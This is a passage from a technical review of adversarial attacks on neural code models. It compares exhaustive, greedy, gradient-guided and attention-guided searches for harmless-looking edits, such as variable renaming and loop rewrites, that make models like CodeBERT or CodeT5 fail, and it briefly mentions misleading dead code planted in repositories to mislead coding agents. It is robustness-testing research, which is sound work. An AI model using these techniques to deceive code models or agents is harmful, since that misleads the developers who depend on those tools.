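| 1 transformation, gradient | 23.3 | 32.0 | 24.6 | 31.6 |
| 5 transformations, random | 18.8 | 31.3 | 24.4 | 31.0 |
| 5 transformations, gradient | 11.5 | 26.3 | 15.5 | 27.3 |

Searching over sequences of transformations and using gradients to choose their details both add to the damage. Across four datasets and the two normally trained models, one transformation with gradient-chosen details did more harm than five with random details in four of the eight cases. Sequences matter because transformations can reinforce each other. For example, unrolling a loop had no effect on seq2seq by itself, but it made other transformations more harmful.

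Adversarial training, in which a model learns from its own worst cases, would normally require this search at every training step. Ramakrishnan and colleagues took several shortcuts. They trained with k = 1, which reduces the number of sequences per function from 32,768 to 8, and built all the sketches before training began. They updated the gradient-chosen tokens only after each pass through the training data, or after every second pass for code2seq. They also used the transformation that did the most harm to a whole batch instead of finding the worst one for each function.

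Training against one transformation also helped against five. On another Java dataset, from CodeSearchNet, the five-transformation attack lowered the normally trained seq2seq's F1 from 32.3 to 9.8 and the adversarially trained one's from 37.8 to 29.7. The second drop is probably an underestimate, because the attack tried only ten sequences. With 20, 30, 40 and 50 sequences, the adversarially trained model's score fell to 28.5, 27.9, 27.6 and 27.4. Ramakrishnan and colleagues conclude that the attack's strength levels off quickly. But 50 sequences are only 0.15% of the total, and the worst result found by random sampling tends to level off like this even if a few rare sequences would do much more damage, so the curve can't show how low the score would go if the attack tried every sequence.

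### Four rules for code translation

In *Assessing and Improving Syntactic Adversarial Robustness of Pre-trained Models for Code Translation*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) kept the search space small enough to enumerate for every test program. They attacked models that translate functions between Java and Python, using four rules that each change a program's structure. The journal version, which has the same title (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), describes the rules in more detail and adds larger models.

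| Rule | Change |
|---|---|
| L (loop) | A `for` loop becomes a `while` loop; in Java, also the reverse |
| E (expression) | `a += b` becomes `a = a + b`, and likewise for `-=`, `*=`, `/=` and `%=` |
| P (permutation) | The `if` and `else` branches change places, and the condition is the opposite |
| C (condition) | `a > b` becomes `b < a`, where both sides are variables |

Each rule is either on or off, so there are at most 2⁴ = 16 combinations. One is the original program, which leaves 15 edited ones. Many functions have fewer because not every rule applies to them. In `longestRun`, only the loop and the comparison `run > best` fit the rules, so the search would test three edited programs. Yang and colleagues also ran tests to check that the edited programs still worked, which is sensible because in Java `a += b` includes a type conversion that `a = a + b` lacks.

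They excluded renaming and code insertion because they considered such edits less readable or less informative. Five graduates then rated 159 pairs of programs on a scale from 0 to 4. For informativeness, the four rules scored 3.64, compared with 3.45 for ALERT and 3.25 for RADAR, two attacks that change names. The readability scores were nearly the same, at 3.55, 3.50 and 3.47.

Yang and colleagues chose enumeration because heuristic searches depend on prior assumptions and may miss the most challenging examples. A better reason is that their objective is 1 if the translation passes all five of a program's tests and 0 otherwise, so a greedy search cannot use it to decide which edit to try next. With at most 15 edited programs, a greedy search could also save only a few queries. However, the objective cannot identify the "most challenging" failure, because all failures score 0 and the search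 stops at the first one.

Of the 200 programs in the test set, CodeT5 translated 152 correctly from Java to Python. The exhaustive search found a failure for 32 of those, an attack success rate of 21.05%. On the same model, ALERT reached 9.87% and RADAR reached 6.58%. Across ten models, all with fewer than 400 million parameters, the exhaustive search's success rate ranged from 17.97% to 43.02% for Java to Python and from 14.29% to 47.46% for Python to Java.

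The attacks used different edits as well as different searches, so these figures do not show that enumeration finds more failures than heuristic search. ALERT, for example, only changes names, and it combines greedy search with a genetic algorithm, which evolves a population of edited programs. In some cases, the exhaustive search also caused fewer failures. When the model PLBART translated from Python to Java, 22.5% of its translations were correct without an attack, 17% after the exhaustive search and 11.5% after RADAR. A fair comparison would run both kinds of search on the same 15 edited programs.

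### Does the search overlook nothing?

Yang and colleagues write that their approach guarantees "that no potential adversarial examples are overlooked". This is too strong even for their own four rules, because the search picks one place at random when a rule fits several places in a program. For a function with two loops, three `+=` statements, one `if`–`else` and two comparisons between variables, the product formula gives 3 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 72 programs if each rule may change at most one place. If every place may change independently, there are 2⁸ = 256. The search tests at most 16 of them, including the original.

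The search can also miss a failure if a wrong translation happens to pass all five tests, because it would count the translation as correct and move on.

The journal version gives direct evidence of failures outside the four rules. Yang and colleagues added ALERT and RADAR to the exhaustive search. Fewer translations survived this combined attack than the exhaustive search alone, for all 12 models and in both directions. The difference was 1 to 9.5 percentage points, or 2 to 19 of the 200 programs. For CodeT5 translating from Java to Python, it was nine programs. It would have been accurate to claim that the search tested every on/off combination of four rules, at one randomly chosen place per rule.

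The same limit applies to the defence, which retrains the models partly on programs edited with the four rules. After retraining, CodeT5 translated 149 of the 200 Java programs correctly, and the exhaustive search found a failure for only one of those 149. This is strong evidence of robustness to the edits that the search tried, but the model had trained on the same kinds of edit, so the result is little evidence of robustness to others, such as renaming or dead code.

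The larger models in the two versions of the study are also old now. The attack succeeded on 11.80% of CodeLlama's correct translations from Java to Python and 13.38% in the other direction. For GPT-4o, the rates were 8.29% and 18.13%. Random variation between runs can inflate these rates, because the search gives the model up to 15 more chances to fail. A model that fails at random on 1% of runs has a 14% chance of failing at least once in 15 runs, even if the edits have no effect.

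## Searching greedily, one edit at a time

For `longestRun`, a greedy search takes at most a few hundred queries instead of 28.6 million, but it lacks the guarantee that a completed exhaustive search provides.

### The standard procedure

Most greedy attacks on code models rename variables in a fixed order. The pseudocode below is a variant of the first stage of ALERT, which Yang, Shi and colleagues presented in *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (2022). The correct label is y, and p is the probability the model assigns to y.

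```
current = original program
p = probability of y on current                      (1 query)

for each variable v:
    hide v behind an "unknown" marker
    importance of v = p - probability of y now       (1 query)

for each variable v, most important first:
    best = current
    for each candidate name n of v:
        skip n if it is not valid in current
        trial = current with v renamed to n
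        run the model on trial                       (1 query)
        if the answer is wrong: return trial
        if y is less probable on trial than on best:
            best = trial
    current = best

return "no adversarial example found"
```

Suppose the model gives the correct label, "arrays", a probability of 0.70 on the original `longestRun`. Hiding `run` lowers this by 0.12, hiding `best` by 0.08 and hiding `values` by 0.05, while hiding `i` or `target` hardly changes it. The search starts with `run`. None of the 30 names it tries changes the answer, but `letters` lowers the probability to 0.58, so the search keeps it. The most damaging name for `best` then lowers the probability to 0.49. With both changes in place, the twelfth name for `values` makes the model answer "strings". The search stops after 1 + 5 + 30 + 30 + 12 = 78 queries, without trying any names for `i` or `target`.

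Every trial includes the edits already made. In this run, the search tests names for `best` only in programs where `run` has become `letters`.

### Counting the queries

With m variables and c candidates for each, the procedure needs at most 1 + m + mc queries. For `longestRun`, the maximum is 1 + 5 + 150 = 156 queries, with one for the original program, five for the importance scores and 150 for the candidate names.

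A more thorough version chooses the variable and its new name together. At each step, it tries every name for every variable it has not yet changed and keeps the best pair. For `longestRun`, the five steps take 150, 120, 90, 60 and 30 queries, so it needs at most 1 + 450 = 451 queries.

| Search | Most queries, 5 variables | Most queries, 10 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, variables ranked once | 156 | 311 |
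| Greedy, variables ranked again after each step | 165 | 355 |
| Greedy, variable and name chosen together | 451 | 1,651 |
| Exhaustive | 28,629,151 | 8.2 × 10¹⁴ |

At 1,000 queries a second, the fixed-order search would take under five minutes on a test set of 1,750 functions like `longestRun`, compared with 580 days for the exhaustive search.

The greedy search tests only 150 of the 28.6 million edited programs, so a failed run proves very little. A search that chooses variable and name together tries all 150 single renamings in its first step, so completing that step without success proves that no single renaming from the lists makes the model fail. The fixed order can't prove this, because it tries the 30 names for the first variable by themselves but usually tries the other 120 only on top of earlier changes. A tester who wants the smallest edit that makes the model fail should therefore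 choose variable and name together, at least for the first step, even though this takes more queries.

### What makes a variable important

Hiding a variable shows how much the model relies on its current name. The tester can only guess from this how much damage the best available new name would do. Renaming `i` to `node` might change the model's output a lot even if hiding `i` barely changes it.

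ALERT hides one occurrence at a time and adds up the drops in probability. Yang, Shi and colleagues chose the sum because a variable that matters little in any one place can still matter if it occurs often. However, the sum can miss a variable whose occurrences are redundant. If the name `run` still appears in four other places, hiding the fifth may not change the probability, and the five drops could add up to almost zero even if hiding all five at once would cause a large drop. Scoring by occurrence also takes more queries. The five variables of `longestRun` occur 18 times in total, so ranking them takes 18 queries instead of five.

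Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *A Black-Box Attack on Code Models via Representation Nearest Neighbor Search*, instead measure how the model responds to real names. Their attack, RNNS, gives each variable 16 preset names in turn, calculates the variance of each label's probability across the 16 programs, and averages these variances over the labels. They call the result uncertainty, but in the terms used above it is variation across equivalent programs.

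The two scores can rank variables differently. Suppose a model with two labels gives the correct one a probability of 0.90. Hiding variable A lowers it to 0.70, and so does every new name for A. Hiding variable B lowers it only to 0.88, but half of the 16 names for B lower it to 0.50 and the others leave it at 0.90. ALERT's score puts A first. RNNS puts B first, because the variance is 0.04 for B and zero for A, and B is the better choice. But variance doesn't distinguish rises from falls, so a variable whose new names only raise the correct label's probability can also rank first. Ranking by variance would take 80 queries on `longestRun`.

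A tester with access to gradients can score every position in a program at once. Bielik and Vechev use such scores for defence. They add up the absolute values of the loss gradient at each position to find the parts of a program that matter for a prediction, then remove the connections that the model can do without. To predict the type returned by a call to `parseInt`, for example, the reduced model needs only the function's name and the fact that it takes two arguments. Renaming those arguments then can't affect the prediction, so any search has fewer useful edit sites.

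Jha and Reddy (2023), in *CodeAttack*, compared attacking highly ranked tokens with attacking random ones on models that translate C# into Java. Attacking the highly ranked tokens did more damage with fewer queries on all three models. But when an attack fails, ranking doesn't reduce the number of queries, because the search tries every variable anyway.

The ranking may not require queries to the model under test. *Attribution guided Adversarial Code Prompt Generation for Code Completion Models* describes an attack that uses gradients to find the important tokens. These tokens were almost identical across 13 code-completion models from seven families, so a tester could rank them on an open model and attack a closed one. On `longestRun`, that would save only five of the 156 queries. It would save more with ALERT's scoring, and the most with an attack that scores every token.

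### Ranking once or after every edit

The standard procedure ranks the variables on the original program and keeps that order throughout the search. This can work poorly when two names give the model the same information. If both `values` and `target` suggest that a function works on an array, hiding either one may have little effect because the other remains, and both then rank near the bottom. Once the search has renamed one of them, the other may be the most important name in the program, but the fixed order does not reflect this.

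Ranking the remaining variables again after each step would correct the order. On `longestRun`, this would take only nine extra queries, with four after the first step, three after the second and two after the third. If the new order moves the decisive variable forward by one place, it saves up to 30 queries.

Both versions try every variable eventually, so recalculating should help most when the tester limits the number of queries or edits. If at most two renamings are allowed, for example, the variable in fifth place is never tried. Recalculating can also make the result worse, because changing the order changes the series of programs tested, and neither order is sure to lead to a failure. None of the papers discussed here compares the two versions on the same model and candidates, so the case for recalculating rests on this reasoning and on how little work it adds.

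### How the main methods differ

CARROT and DAMP belong here too, along with ALERT, CodeAttack and RNNS. *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models* (Tian, Chen and Jin, 2023) describes CARROT, which other researchers developed. DAMP is the gradient attack of Yefet and colleagues.

| Method | Which site comes first | Candidates | When it keeps an edit |
|---|---|---|---|
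| ALERT, greedy stage | The variable with the largest summed drop when the attack hides its occurrences | Names that fit the context and resemble the original | Always keeps the best new name for each variable |
| CodeAttack | The token whose hiding most lowers the scores of the correct output | CodeBERT's 50 likeliest replacements, filtered by type of token | Keeps one replacement per token |
| RNNS | The variable whose new names cause the most variation | 60 real variable names per round | When the correct label's probability reaches a new low |
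| CARROT | Gradients and changes in prediction guide the choice | New names and dead code | When it improves on the current program |
| DAMP | Works on one variable only | Names with the highest values after a gradient step | Follows the top names for a fixed number of steps |

The published results for these five methods date from 2019 to 2023 and cover only small models, so they don't show how well the same searches would work on current large models.

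#### ALERT

ALERT looks for names that a programmer might plausibly have chosen. For each occurrence of a variable, a pre-trained model such as CodeBERT fills in the blank with 60 suggestions. ALERT keeps the 30 whose embeddings (numerical representations) are most similar to the original name's. In one C function, renaming `buffer` to `queue` changed CodeBERT's answer.

The published algorithm makes this selection for each occurrence and then merges the lists, so a variable can have more than 30 names. The limit would be 150 for `run`, which occurs five times, and 540 for all of `longestRun`, although the lists are likely to overlap.

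ALERT's greedy stage also differs from the pseudocode above in that it compares the new names only with each other, not with the current name. If all 30 names for a variable raise the model's confidence in the right answer, ALERT still applies the one that raises it least and continues from a worse position. Including the current program in the comparison would require no extra queries, because the search already has that program's score.

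Yang, Shi and colleagues compared the greedy stage with MHM, which picks variables and new names at random and then uses the model's confidence to decide whether to keep each change. Both searches chose from the same names. The table gives their attack success rates.

| Task | CodeBERT, MHM | CodeBERT, greedy | GraphCodeBERT, MHM | GraphCodeBERT, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability detection | 35.66% | 49.42% | 55.17% | 71.98% |
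| Clone detection | 20.05% | 23.20% | 3.42% | 6.75% |
| Authorship attribution | 19.27% | 30.28% | 32.11% | 46.79% |

The greedy stage also used 82.57% fewer queries. Because the candidates were the same, this comparison is better evidence about the search itself than most in the field. The authorship figures are the least precise because they all correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 109 files, so each file changes the rate by almost a percentage point. If the greedy stage fails, ALERT continues with a genetic algorithm, which raised the success rates by a further 1.2 to 14.7 points.

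#### CodeAttack

CodeAttack targets models that generate text or code, and tries to lower output quality by a set amount. It measures the quality of summaries with BLEU, and that of translations and repairs with CodeBLEU, a variant for code. It ranks all the tokens in the program, including keywords and operators, by how much hiding each one lowers the model's raw scores for the correct output. Then it replaces them one by one. A replacement must be the same type of token as the original and may contain at most one operator more or fewer. The attack may change up to 40% of the tokens.

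CodeAttack lowered CodeT5's CodeBLEU score for C#-to-Java translation from 73.99 to 61.72 and succeeded on 89.3% of programs, with an average of 37 queries. It lowered CodeBERT's BLEU score for summarising PHP functions from 19.76 to 10.88, with a success rate of 88.32% and 204 queries. Ranking alone takes one query per token, so an average of 37 is possible only if the programs are very short or the count excludes ranking.

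The edits behind these success rates often break the program, so the rates do not measure adversarial examples as defined here. In one of Jha and Reddy's examples, the attack replaces `byte` with `bytes` in the type of a C# parameter. Three annotators checked samples of the edited code and judged only 70% of the C#, 60% of the Java and 76% of the Python to be syntactically correct. Some of the syntactically correct code may still behave differently from the original. A worse translation of a broken program is little evidence of whether the model can handle harmless edits.

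#### RNNS

ALERT tries a fixed list of names once. RNNS instead uses the results so far to decide which names to try next. It starts with a large collection of variable names from real code and converts each into a vector with an encoder E, a network trained to represent names. For each variable, it runs up to six rounds of 60 names. Each round tries the names closest to a search point s:

s = E(current name) + d

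Here d is a running average of the changes that helped:

new d = 0.8 × old d + 0.2 × [E(current name) − E(previous name)]

In the first round, d is zero, so RNNS tries the names closest to the original. If replacing `run` with `line` lowers the probability of the correct label, RNNS searches slightly further in the same direction in the next round. Finding the nearest names requires only the encoder, so it needs no queries. Every new name must also be close to the original in meaning and differ from it in length by fewer than four characters.

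RNNS keeps a name only if it lowers the correct label's probability below the lowest value so far. The published algorithm starts this threshold at 1 instead of at the label's probability on the original program, so the first name tried almost always passes, even if it makes the model more confident in the correct label.

Zhang and colleagues report success rates of 69.18% for RNNS and 52.29% for ALERT against CodeBERT on vulnerability detection. The ALERT figure is close to the 53.62% its developers reported, which suggests that Zhang and colleagues ran it properly. They tested RNNS, ALERT and MHM on 18 combinations of model and task. RNNS had the highest success rate in all 18 and used the fewest queries in eight.

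Much of the advantage may come from the names rather than the search. RNNS can try up to 360 names per variable, many more than ALERT usually has. When Zhang and colleagues kept the same search but removed the limits on the names' meaning and length, the success rate for CodeBERT on authorship attribution rose from 73.39% to 91.74%, while the average number of queries fell from 1,030 to 448.

RNNS averaged 588 queries against CodeBERT on vulnerability detection, compared with 1,080 for ALERT, but ALERT's count includes its genetic stage. On `longestRun`, RNNS could need up to 1 + 80 + 1,800 = 1,881 queries, twelve times as many as the standard greedy search.

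Zhang and colleagues point out that RNNS never goes back a step when the correct label's probability rises. Backtracking might raise the success rate, but it would require more queries. RNNS is also poor at making a model give a particular wrong answer. In authorship attribution with 66 possible authors, its targeted version succeeded on 6.4% of inputs.

#### CARROT

CARROT uses hill climbing, which checks programs one edit away from the current one, moves to a better one, and stops when none is better. Such a search doesn't have to handle the variables in a fixed order and can return to one it has already changed. According to Tian and colleagues, CARROT can rename identifiers or insert dead code, and it uses both gradients and changes in the model's predictions to choose between them. It therefore needs access to the model's weights, unlike ALERT and RNNS.

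Tian and colleagues tested CARROT and ALERT against their own attack, CODA, on CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5, using five tasks for each model. CODA takes names and structures from programs with a different label and runs the model only to check whether an edit has worked. On average, it found 88.05% more faults than CARROT and 72.51% more than ALERT. The full set of tests took 197 hours with CODA, 291 with CARROT and 375 with ALERT. CODA's developers ran this comparison themselves. The three attacks also use different edits, so the results are better evidence about the complete tools than about hill climbing.

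### Following the gradient to a new name

DAMP estimates the effect of every name in the model's vocabulary at once and then runs the model only on the most promising candidates.

A neural code model usually stores the embedding of each name in its vocabulary as one row of a large table, and looks up a name by its row number. This number isn't useful for calculating a gradient, because there is nothing between row 17 and row 18, and the names in neighbouring rows may be unrelated.

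DAMP therefore represents the variable's name as a one-hot vector v, a list with one entry for each name in the vocabulary. The entry for the current name is 1 and all the others are 0. Multiplying v by the table gives the same embedding as before, but now the loss J has a gradient with respect to every entry. For an untargeted attack, DAMP takes a step up the gradient of the loss for the correct label y:

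v′ = v + η ∇J(y)

For a targeted attack, it takes a step down the gradient of the loss for the target t:

v′ = v − η ∇J(t)

The model's weights stay fixed, and η is the step size. By the chain rule, a name's entry in the gradient is the dot product of its embedding with the gradient at each occurrence of the variable, summed over all occurrences. One gradient computation therefore gives a score for every name.

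The step produces a mixture of names, which can't be used in source code, so DAMP picks the name with the largest entry. Suppose the vocabulary contains only `best`, `peak`, `node` and `total`, and the variable is currently `best`, so v = (1, 0, 0, 0). If the gradient is (0.1, 0.4, 0.9, −0.2) and η is 2, then v′ = (1.2, 0.8, 1.8, −0.4), and DAMP picks `node`. With η = 0.5, v′ would be (1.05, 0.2, 0.45, −0.1), and the name would remain `best` because its entry is still the largest.

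The gradient describes the effect of a very small change, but renaming `best` to `node` is a large one, so DAMP has to run the model on the renamed program to see whether the prediction has changed. If the attack hasn't succeeded, DAMP computes a new gradient for the renamed program. It can also follow several of the top names instead of one. Against code2vec, Yefet and colleagues followed two names at each of two steps, so they tried at most 2 + 4 = 6 names. They also checked that no new name clashed with an existing variable.

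DAMP changed 94% of code2vec's correct predictions of Java method names by renaming one variable. Random names changed 65.9% with the same number of attempts, so the model was fragile even without a clever search. Adding an unused variable with a name chosen by DAMP changed 78.17%.

The success of targeted attacks varied widely by target label. DAMP made code2vec predict `mergeFrom` in 89.61% of cases but `clear` in only 17.20%. For four of the ten target labels, DAMP's gradient-guided search did worse than a simple count-based method that chose the variable names occurring most exclusively with the target label in the training data.

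Yefet and colleagues also attacked two graph neural networks, GGNN and GNN-FiLM, which read a program as a network of connected elements. The models had to choose which of up to five variables belonged in a gap in C# code. DAMP changed 42.01% of GGNN's correct answers and 16.45% of GNN-FiLM's by renaming an unrelated variable. Both models read names letter by letter, so DAMP chose individual characters instead of whole names and produced names such as `scsqbhj`.

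Yang, Shi and colleagues argue that DAMP can't be applied to CodeBERT. CodeBERT splits a name such as `index2dict` into the pieces `index`, `2` and `dict`, so its vocabulary has no single entry for the whole name.

### Using attention to avoid queries

A transformer, the type of network behind CodeBERT and most later code models, assigns attention weights to the tokens it reads. These weights indicate roughly which parts of the code most influence the model's calculations. *AACEGEN Attention Guided Adversarial Code Example Generation for Deep Code Models* (2024) used them to guide edits, partly because earlier attacks ran the model so often.

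In *Cost-effective adversarial attacks against Code LLM with model attention*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) use attention to discard candidates before querying the model. They compared edited programs that fooled a model with others that did not. In the successful ones, the model's attention had shifted significantly from the original program, and the direction of the shift strongly affected whether the attack worked.

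Their tool, ADVSEL, contains two small stand-in models. One estimates how far an edit would shift the attention and filters out unpromising edits. The other predicts whether the shift would lead towards a wrong answer. An existing attack still generates the edits, and ADVSEL selects which of them to test with a query.

In tests with five code models, four tasks and three attacks, ADVSEL reduced queries by 34.98% to 42.91% and running time by 20.84% to 21.45%. Time fell by less than queries, presumably because the stand-in models take time to run. The attack success rate fell by only 0.62% to 0.70%, so the filter seldom rejected an edit that an attack needed. If the same reduction in queries applied to the greedy search of `longestRun`, the maximum would fall from 156 queries to about 90 to 100. The reduction matters more to a tester who pays for each query than to one who runs a small model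 locally.

As with any search that skips programs on a guess, a failed run leaves the discarded edits untested.

### What "greedy" can mean

Attacks described as "greedy" do not all follow the same procedure. ALERT's greedy stage can accept a change that makes the attack less likely to succeed. RNNS can rename the same variable several times before moving on, so it can revise the new name but not the order in which it visits variables. Jha and Reddy describe CodeAttack as a greedy search, but their published pseudocode has no step that compares the failed replacements. Read literally, the pseudocode keeps the last replacement tried for each token rather than the most damaging one.

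The worst-case search that Bielik and Vechev use in training can cause similar confusion. It looks for the most damaging set of modifications. A program could build such a set one modification at a time, or draw whole sequences at random and keep the most damaging one. This report calls only the first method greedy, even if a paper uses the word for both.

A tester who wants to reproduce a "greedy" attack should therefore check in the code whether the search compares each new edit with leaving the program as it is, whether it can change an earlier choice, and whether it picks the best candidate or the first one that helps. Any of these can change both the number of queries and the program that the search returns.

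## Why greedy search gets stuck, and how it shows

A greedy search can fail on a program even though some combination of its candidate edits would fool the model. The two invented examples below show how. Both use a classifier with two labels, so the predicted label changes when the true label's probability falls below 0.5.

### Two edits that only work together

The first example has two possible edits, a and b, at different sites.

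| Edits made | Probability of the true label |
|---|---|
| None | 0.80 |
| a | 0.85 |
| b | 0.83 |
| a and b | 0.30 |

Each of the two edits by itself makes the model more confident in the correct answer. A search that accepts only improvements therefore rejects both and stops after three queries. A fourth query, testing the two edits together, would have found the adversarial example.

This could happen with real names. Renaming only `best` to `node`, or only `run` to `edge`, might not change a model's prediction that `longestRun` deals with arrays, but the two new names together suggest a graph.

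The original program is a local optimum because neither edit is acceptable as a first step, so visiting the sites in a different order doesn't help. ALERT's greedy stage would succeed here because it never keeps an old name. It would accept a at 0.85 and then reach 0.30 with b.

### A good first edit that leads to a dead end

In the second example, the variable x can take the name a1 or a2, and the variable y can take the name b.

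| | y unchanged | y becomes b |
|---|---|---|
| x unchanged | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| x becomes a1 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| x becomes a2 | 0.65 | 0.20 |

Of the three possible first steps, a1 lowers the probability most, so greedy search takes it. Adding b then gives 0.55. No variables remain, and the model still answers correctly. The search never tries a2 together with b, which would have given 0.20.

This time, the order of renaming matters. If the search starts with y, it keeps b, because 0.78 is slightly better than 0.80. It then compares a1 and a2 with b in place and picks a2. A search that could rename x a second time would also succeed, by replacing a1 with a2 at the end.

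Both searches would still get stuck if they used the loss or the margin instead of the probability, because with two labels all three objectives rank the edited programs in the same order, and greedy search depends only on that order.

### Five causes and their signs

A tester who logs every score can often tell why a search got stuck.

| Cause | What goes wrong | Sign in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Interacting edits | The effect of an edit depends on the other edits | The same name has very different effects at different steps |
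| Irrevocable choices | An early name rules out a better combination | Other orders end with other scores |
| Outdated ranking | The order reflects only the original program | Variables near the end produce the largest gains |
| Flat objective | The search can't tell candidates apart | Every candidate in a step has the same score |
| Name already used | An earlier edit has taken the name | The search skips strong candidates as invalid |

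Interactions between edits cause every outdated ranking and most of the mistakes that greedy search cannot undo. If each edit had the same effect regardless of the others, a correct ranking would stay correct, and the search would have no reason to change a name it had already chosen unless the same name suited two variables.

That exception can defeat greedy search even when the effects simply add up. Suppose the original probability is 0.80 and the lists for `best` and `run` overlap:

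| Variable | New name | Fall in probability |
|---|---|---|
| `best` | `peak` | 0.20 |
| `best` | `top` | 0.16 |
| `run` | `peak` | 0.18 |
| `run` | `mark` | 0.05 |

Greedy search gives `peak` to `best`, which leaves only `mark` for `run`, so the probability ends at 0.55. Giving `peak` to `run` and `top` to `best` would lower it to 0.46 and change the answer. Using a separate list of names for each variable, as in the running example, prevents this but leaves each variable with fewer names to choose from.

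A comparison that bears on outdated rankings is available for text classifiers but missing for code models. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) ran different searches with the same permitted word replacements. The table shows their results for the language model BERT on short film reviews, with replacements from the HowNet dictionary.

| How the search chose the next word | Attack success rate | Average queries |
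|---|---|---|
| Random order | 48.8% | 49 |
| Fixed order, based on hiding each word | 53.6% | 58 |
| Fixed order, based on hiding each word and on its best replacement | 73.6% | 205 |
| Word and replacement chosen together at every step | 78.6% | 214 |

Choosing afresh at every step beat the simplest importance ranking by 25 points. A fixed order that took real replacements into account closed 20 of those points, so in these tests most of the gap came from ranking words by the wrong quantity rather than from failing to update the ranking. On longer Yelp reviews, that fixed order did slightly better than choosing afresh, at 95.1% against 93.2%.

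### When greedy search finds the optimum

Greedy search is safe if the objective is separable, meaning that it is a sum of independent effects, one per site:

J = J₀ + g₁(n₁) + g₂(n₂) + … + gₘ(nₘ)

J₀ is the value for the original program, and gᵢ(nᵢ) is the effect of giving variable i the name nᵢ. The best name for `run` is then the same whatever the other variables are called. As long as one variable's name never rules out a name for another, a greedy search that keeps the original name when nothing beats it finds the optimum, whatever order it renames the variables in. For `longestRun`, the greedy search tries 150 renamings and does as well as an exhaustive search of 28.6 million programs.

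The order of edits matters again when their number is limited. A search that chooses each variable and its new name together picks the largest effects first, which is optimal. A search with a fixed order may use up its edits on variables that only seemed important.

Greedy search finds the best combination of edits even if their effects don't add up in the objective itself, as long as they add up on some scale that ranks programs the same way. For a model with two labels, a natural scale is the log-odds, ln[p / (1 − p)], where p is the true label's probability. Suppose the log-odds start at 3 and each of four edits lowers them by 1. The probability falls from 0.95 to 0.88, 0.73, 0.50 and 0.27. These unequal falls look like interaction, but greedy search still finds the best combination. Testers should therefore look for interactions in the log-odds as well as in the probability.

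Gradient attacks make the problem separable by approximating the model. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2018) replaces the model's output with a linear estimate based on its gradient, so that the estimated effects of different word replacements add up exactly. This simplified problem is quick to solve, but the solution may be poor for the real model because replacing a word is a large change. On a fake-news classifier, with at most 20% of words changed, a pure gradient attack succeeded on 12.8% of inputs, compared with 28.4% for a greedy search that ran the model on each replacement.

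### Diminishing returns and the 63% guarantee

A weaker condition still limits how badly greedy search can do. Write f(S) for the total improvement in the objective from a set of edits S, so that f is zero when S is empty. The function f is submodular if an edit never gains more when other edits are already in place:

f(X ∪ {e}) − f(X) ≥ f(Y ∪ {e}) − f(Y), whenever X ⊆ Y and e is not in Y

It is monotone if adding an edit never makes the objective worse. Suppose f is non-negative, monotone and submodular, and the tester allows at most k edits, each of which the search either makes or leaves out. A theorem from 1978 then guarantees that greedy search achieves at least this share of the best possible improvement:

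1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ

The share is 75% for two edits and 67% for five. As k grows, it approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

To see why, suppose the current program's value is G below the best set's. Adding the whole best set to the current edits would gain at least G, because f is monotone. Returns diminish, so the separate gains of those k edits, each measured on the current program, must add up to at least G. At least one of them must gain G/k or more. Greedy search picks an edit at least that good, so each step closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap.

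Renaming is harder because each variable can take only one of its candidate names, which lowers the guarantee for greedy search to half of the optimum. If two variables also can't share a name, the guarantee drops to a third of the optimum.

Even when the guarantee holds, the attack can fail. Suppose the model gives the true label a probability of 0.90. Renaming x to a1 lowers this by 0.31, renaming x to a2 lowers it by 0.30, and renaming y to b also lowers it by 0.30. a1 and b remove the same clue, so adding b after a1 has no effect. a2 and b together lower the probability by 0.60. Greedy search chooses a1 and ends at 0.59, while the best pair reaches 0.30. The drop of 0.31 is 52% of the largest possible drop, which satisfies the guarantee, but the model still predicts the true label.

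Neither of the two opening examples is submodular. In the first, b raises the probability by 0.03 on the original program but lowers it by 0.55 once a is in place. In the second, b lowers it by 0.02 on the original and by 0.45 after a2.

### Why the guarantee need not apply to code models

Lei and colleagues used this theory to explain why greedy attacks on text classifiers often work. They proved that finding the best set of replacements is NP-hard in general, so no known fast method always solves it. They also proved that the objective is submodular for two simplified kinds of network.

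The theorem covers a convolutional network, which applies filters to short windows of words, and a recurrent network whose memory is a single number. For the convolutional network, the proof requires that the windows don't overlap, that the last layer has no negative weights, and that there is no softmax, the function that turns raw scores into probabilities. It also considers only replacements that increase every filter's response. For the recurrent network, the relevant weights must be positive, and the activation function must rise more and more slowly as its input grows. Common activation functions such as the sigmoid don't do this over their full range. The recurrent model in the experiments was an LSTM with 512 hidden units, so the theorem didn't apply to it.

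The 63% guarantee also doesn't carry over directly to an ordinary greedy attack, which fixes one name at a time and never computes the f used in the theory. Lei and colleagues define f(S) as the best result that any choice of replacements at the positions in S can achieve. This makes f monotone, because leaving a word unchanged is always allowed. But to compute f for all five variables of `longestRun`, a tester would have to search all 28.6 million combinations.

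There are further reasons to doubt that code models satisfy submodularity. In a transformer, the influence of one token depends on the others, so a new name can matter more after another has changed. Softmax can also produce growing returns even when edits are independent. In the log-odds example, the first three edits lowered the probability by 0.07, 0.15 and 0.23. Greedy search still succeeds in that example, so violating submodularity removes the guarantee but does not prove that the search will fail.

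More edits can also make an attack weaker. When Mahmud and colleagues planted too many pieces of misleading dead code in a repository, the agents often noticed and restored the original files, for instance with `git reset`. A single extra edit could therefore undo all the others, which cannot happen if the objective is monotone.

Lei and colleagues' attack gives some evidence that combinations matter. Each round, it uses gradients to select five words and then tries combinations of their replacements. On a convolutional network, it succeeded on 45.4% of news articles, compared with 28.4% for changing one word at a time with the same permitted replacements. The rates were 45.3% and 24.9% for emails, and 55.9% and 45.0% for Yelp reviews. Part of the advantage may come from random dropout, which was switched on in the network during the attack. Lei and colleagues note that this noise can hide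 the effect of a single replacement.

### Whether edits reinforce each other in recent agents

Recent studies of AI agents have compared combined edits with the same kinds of edit applied separately. None used greedy search, but these comparisons test whether the edits' effects add up.

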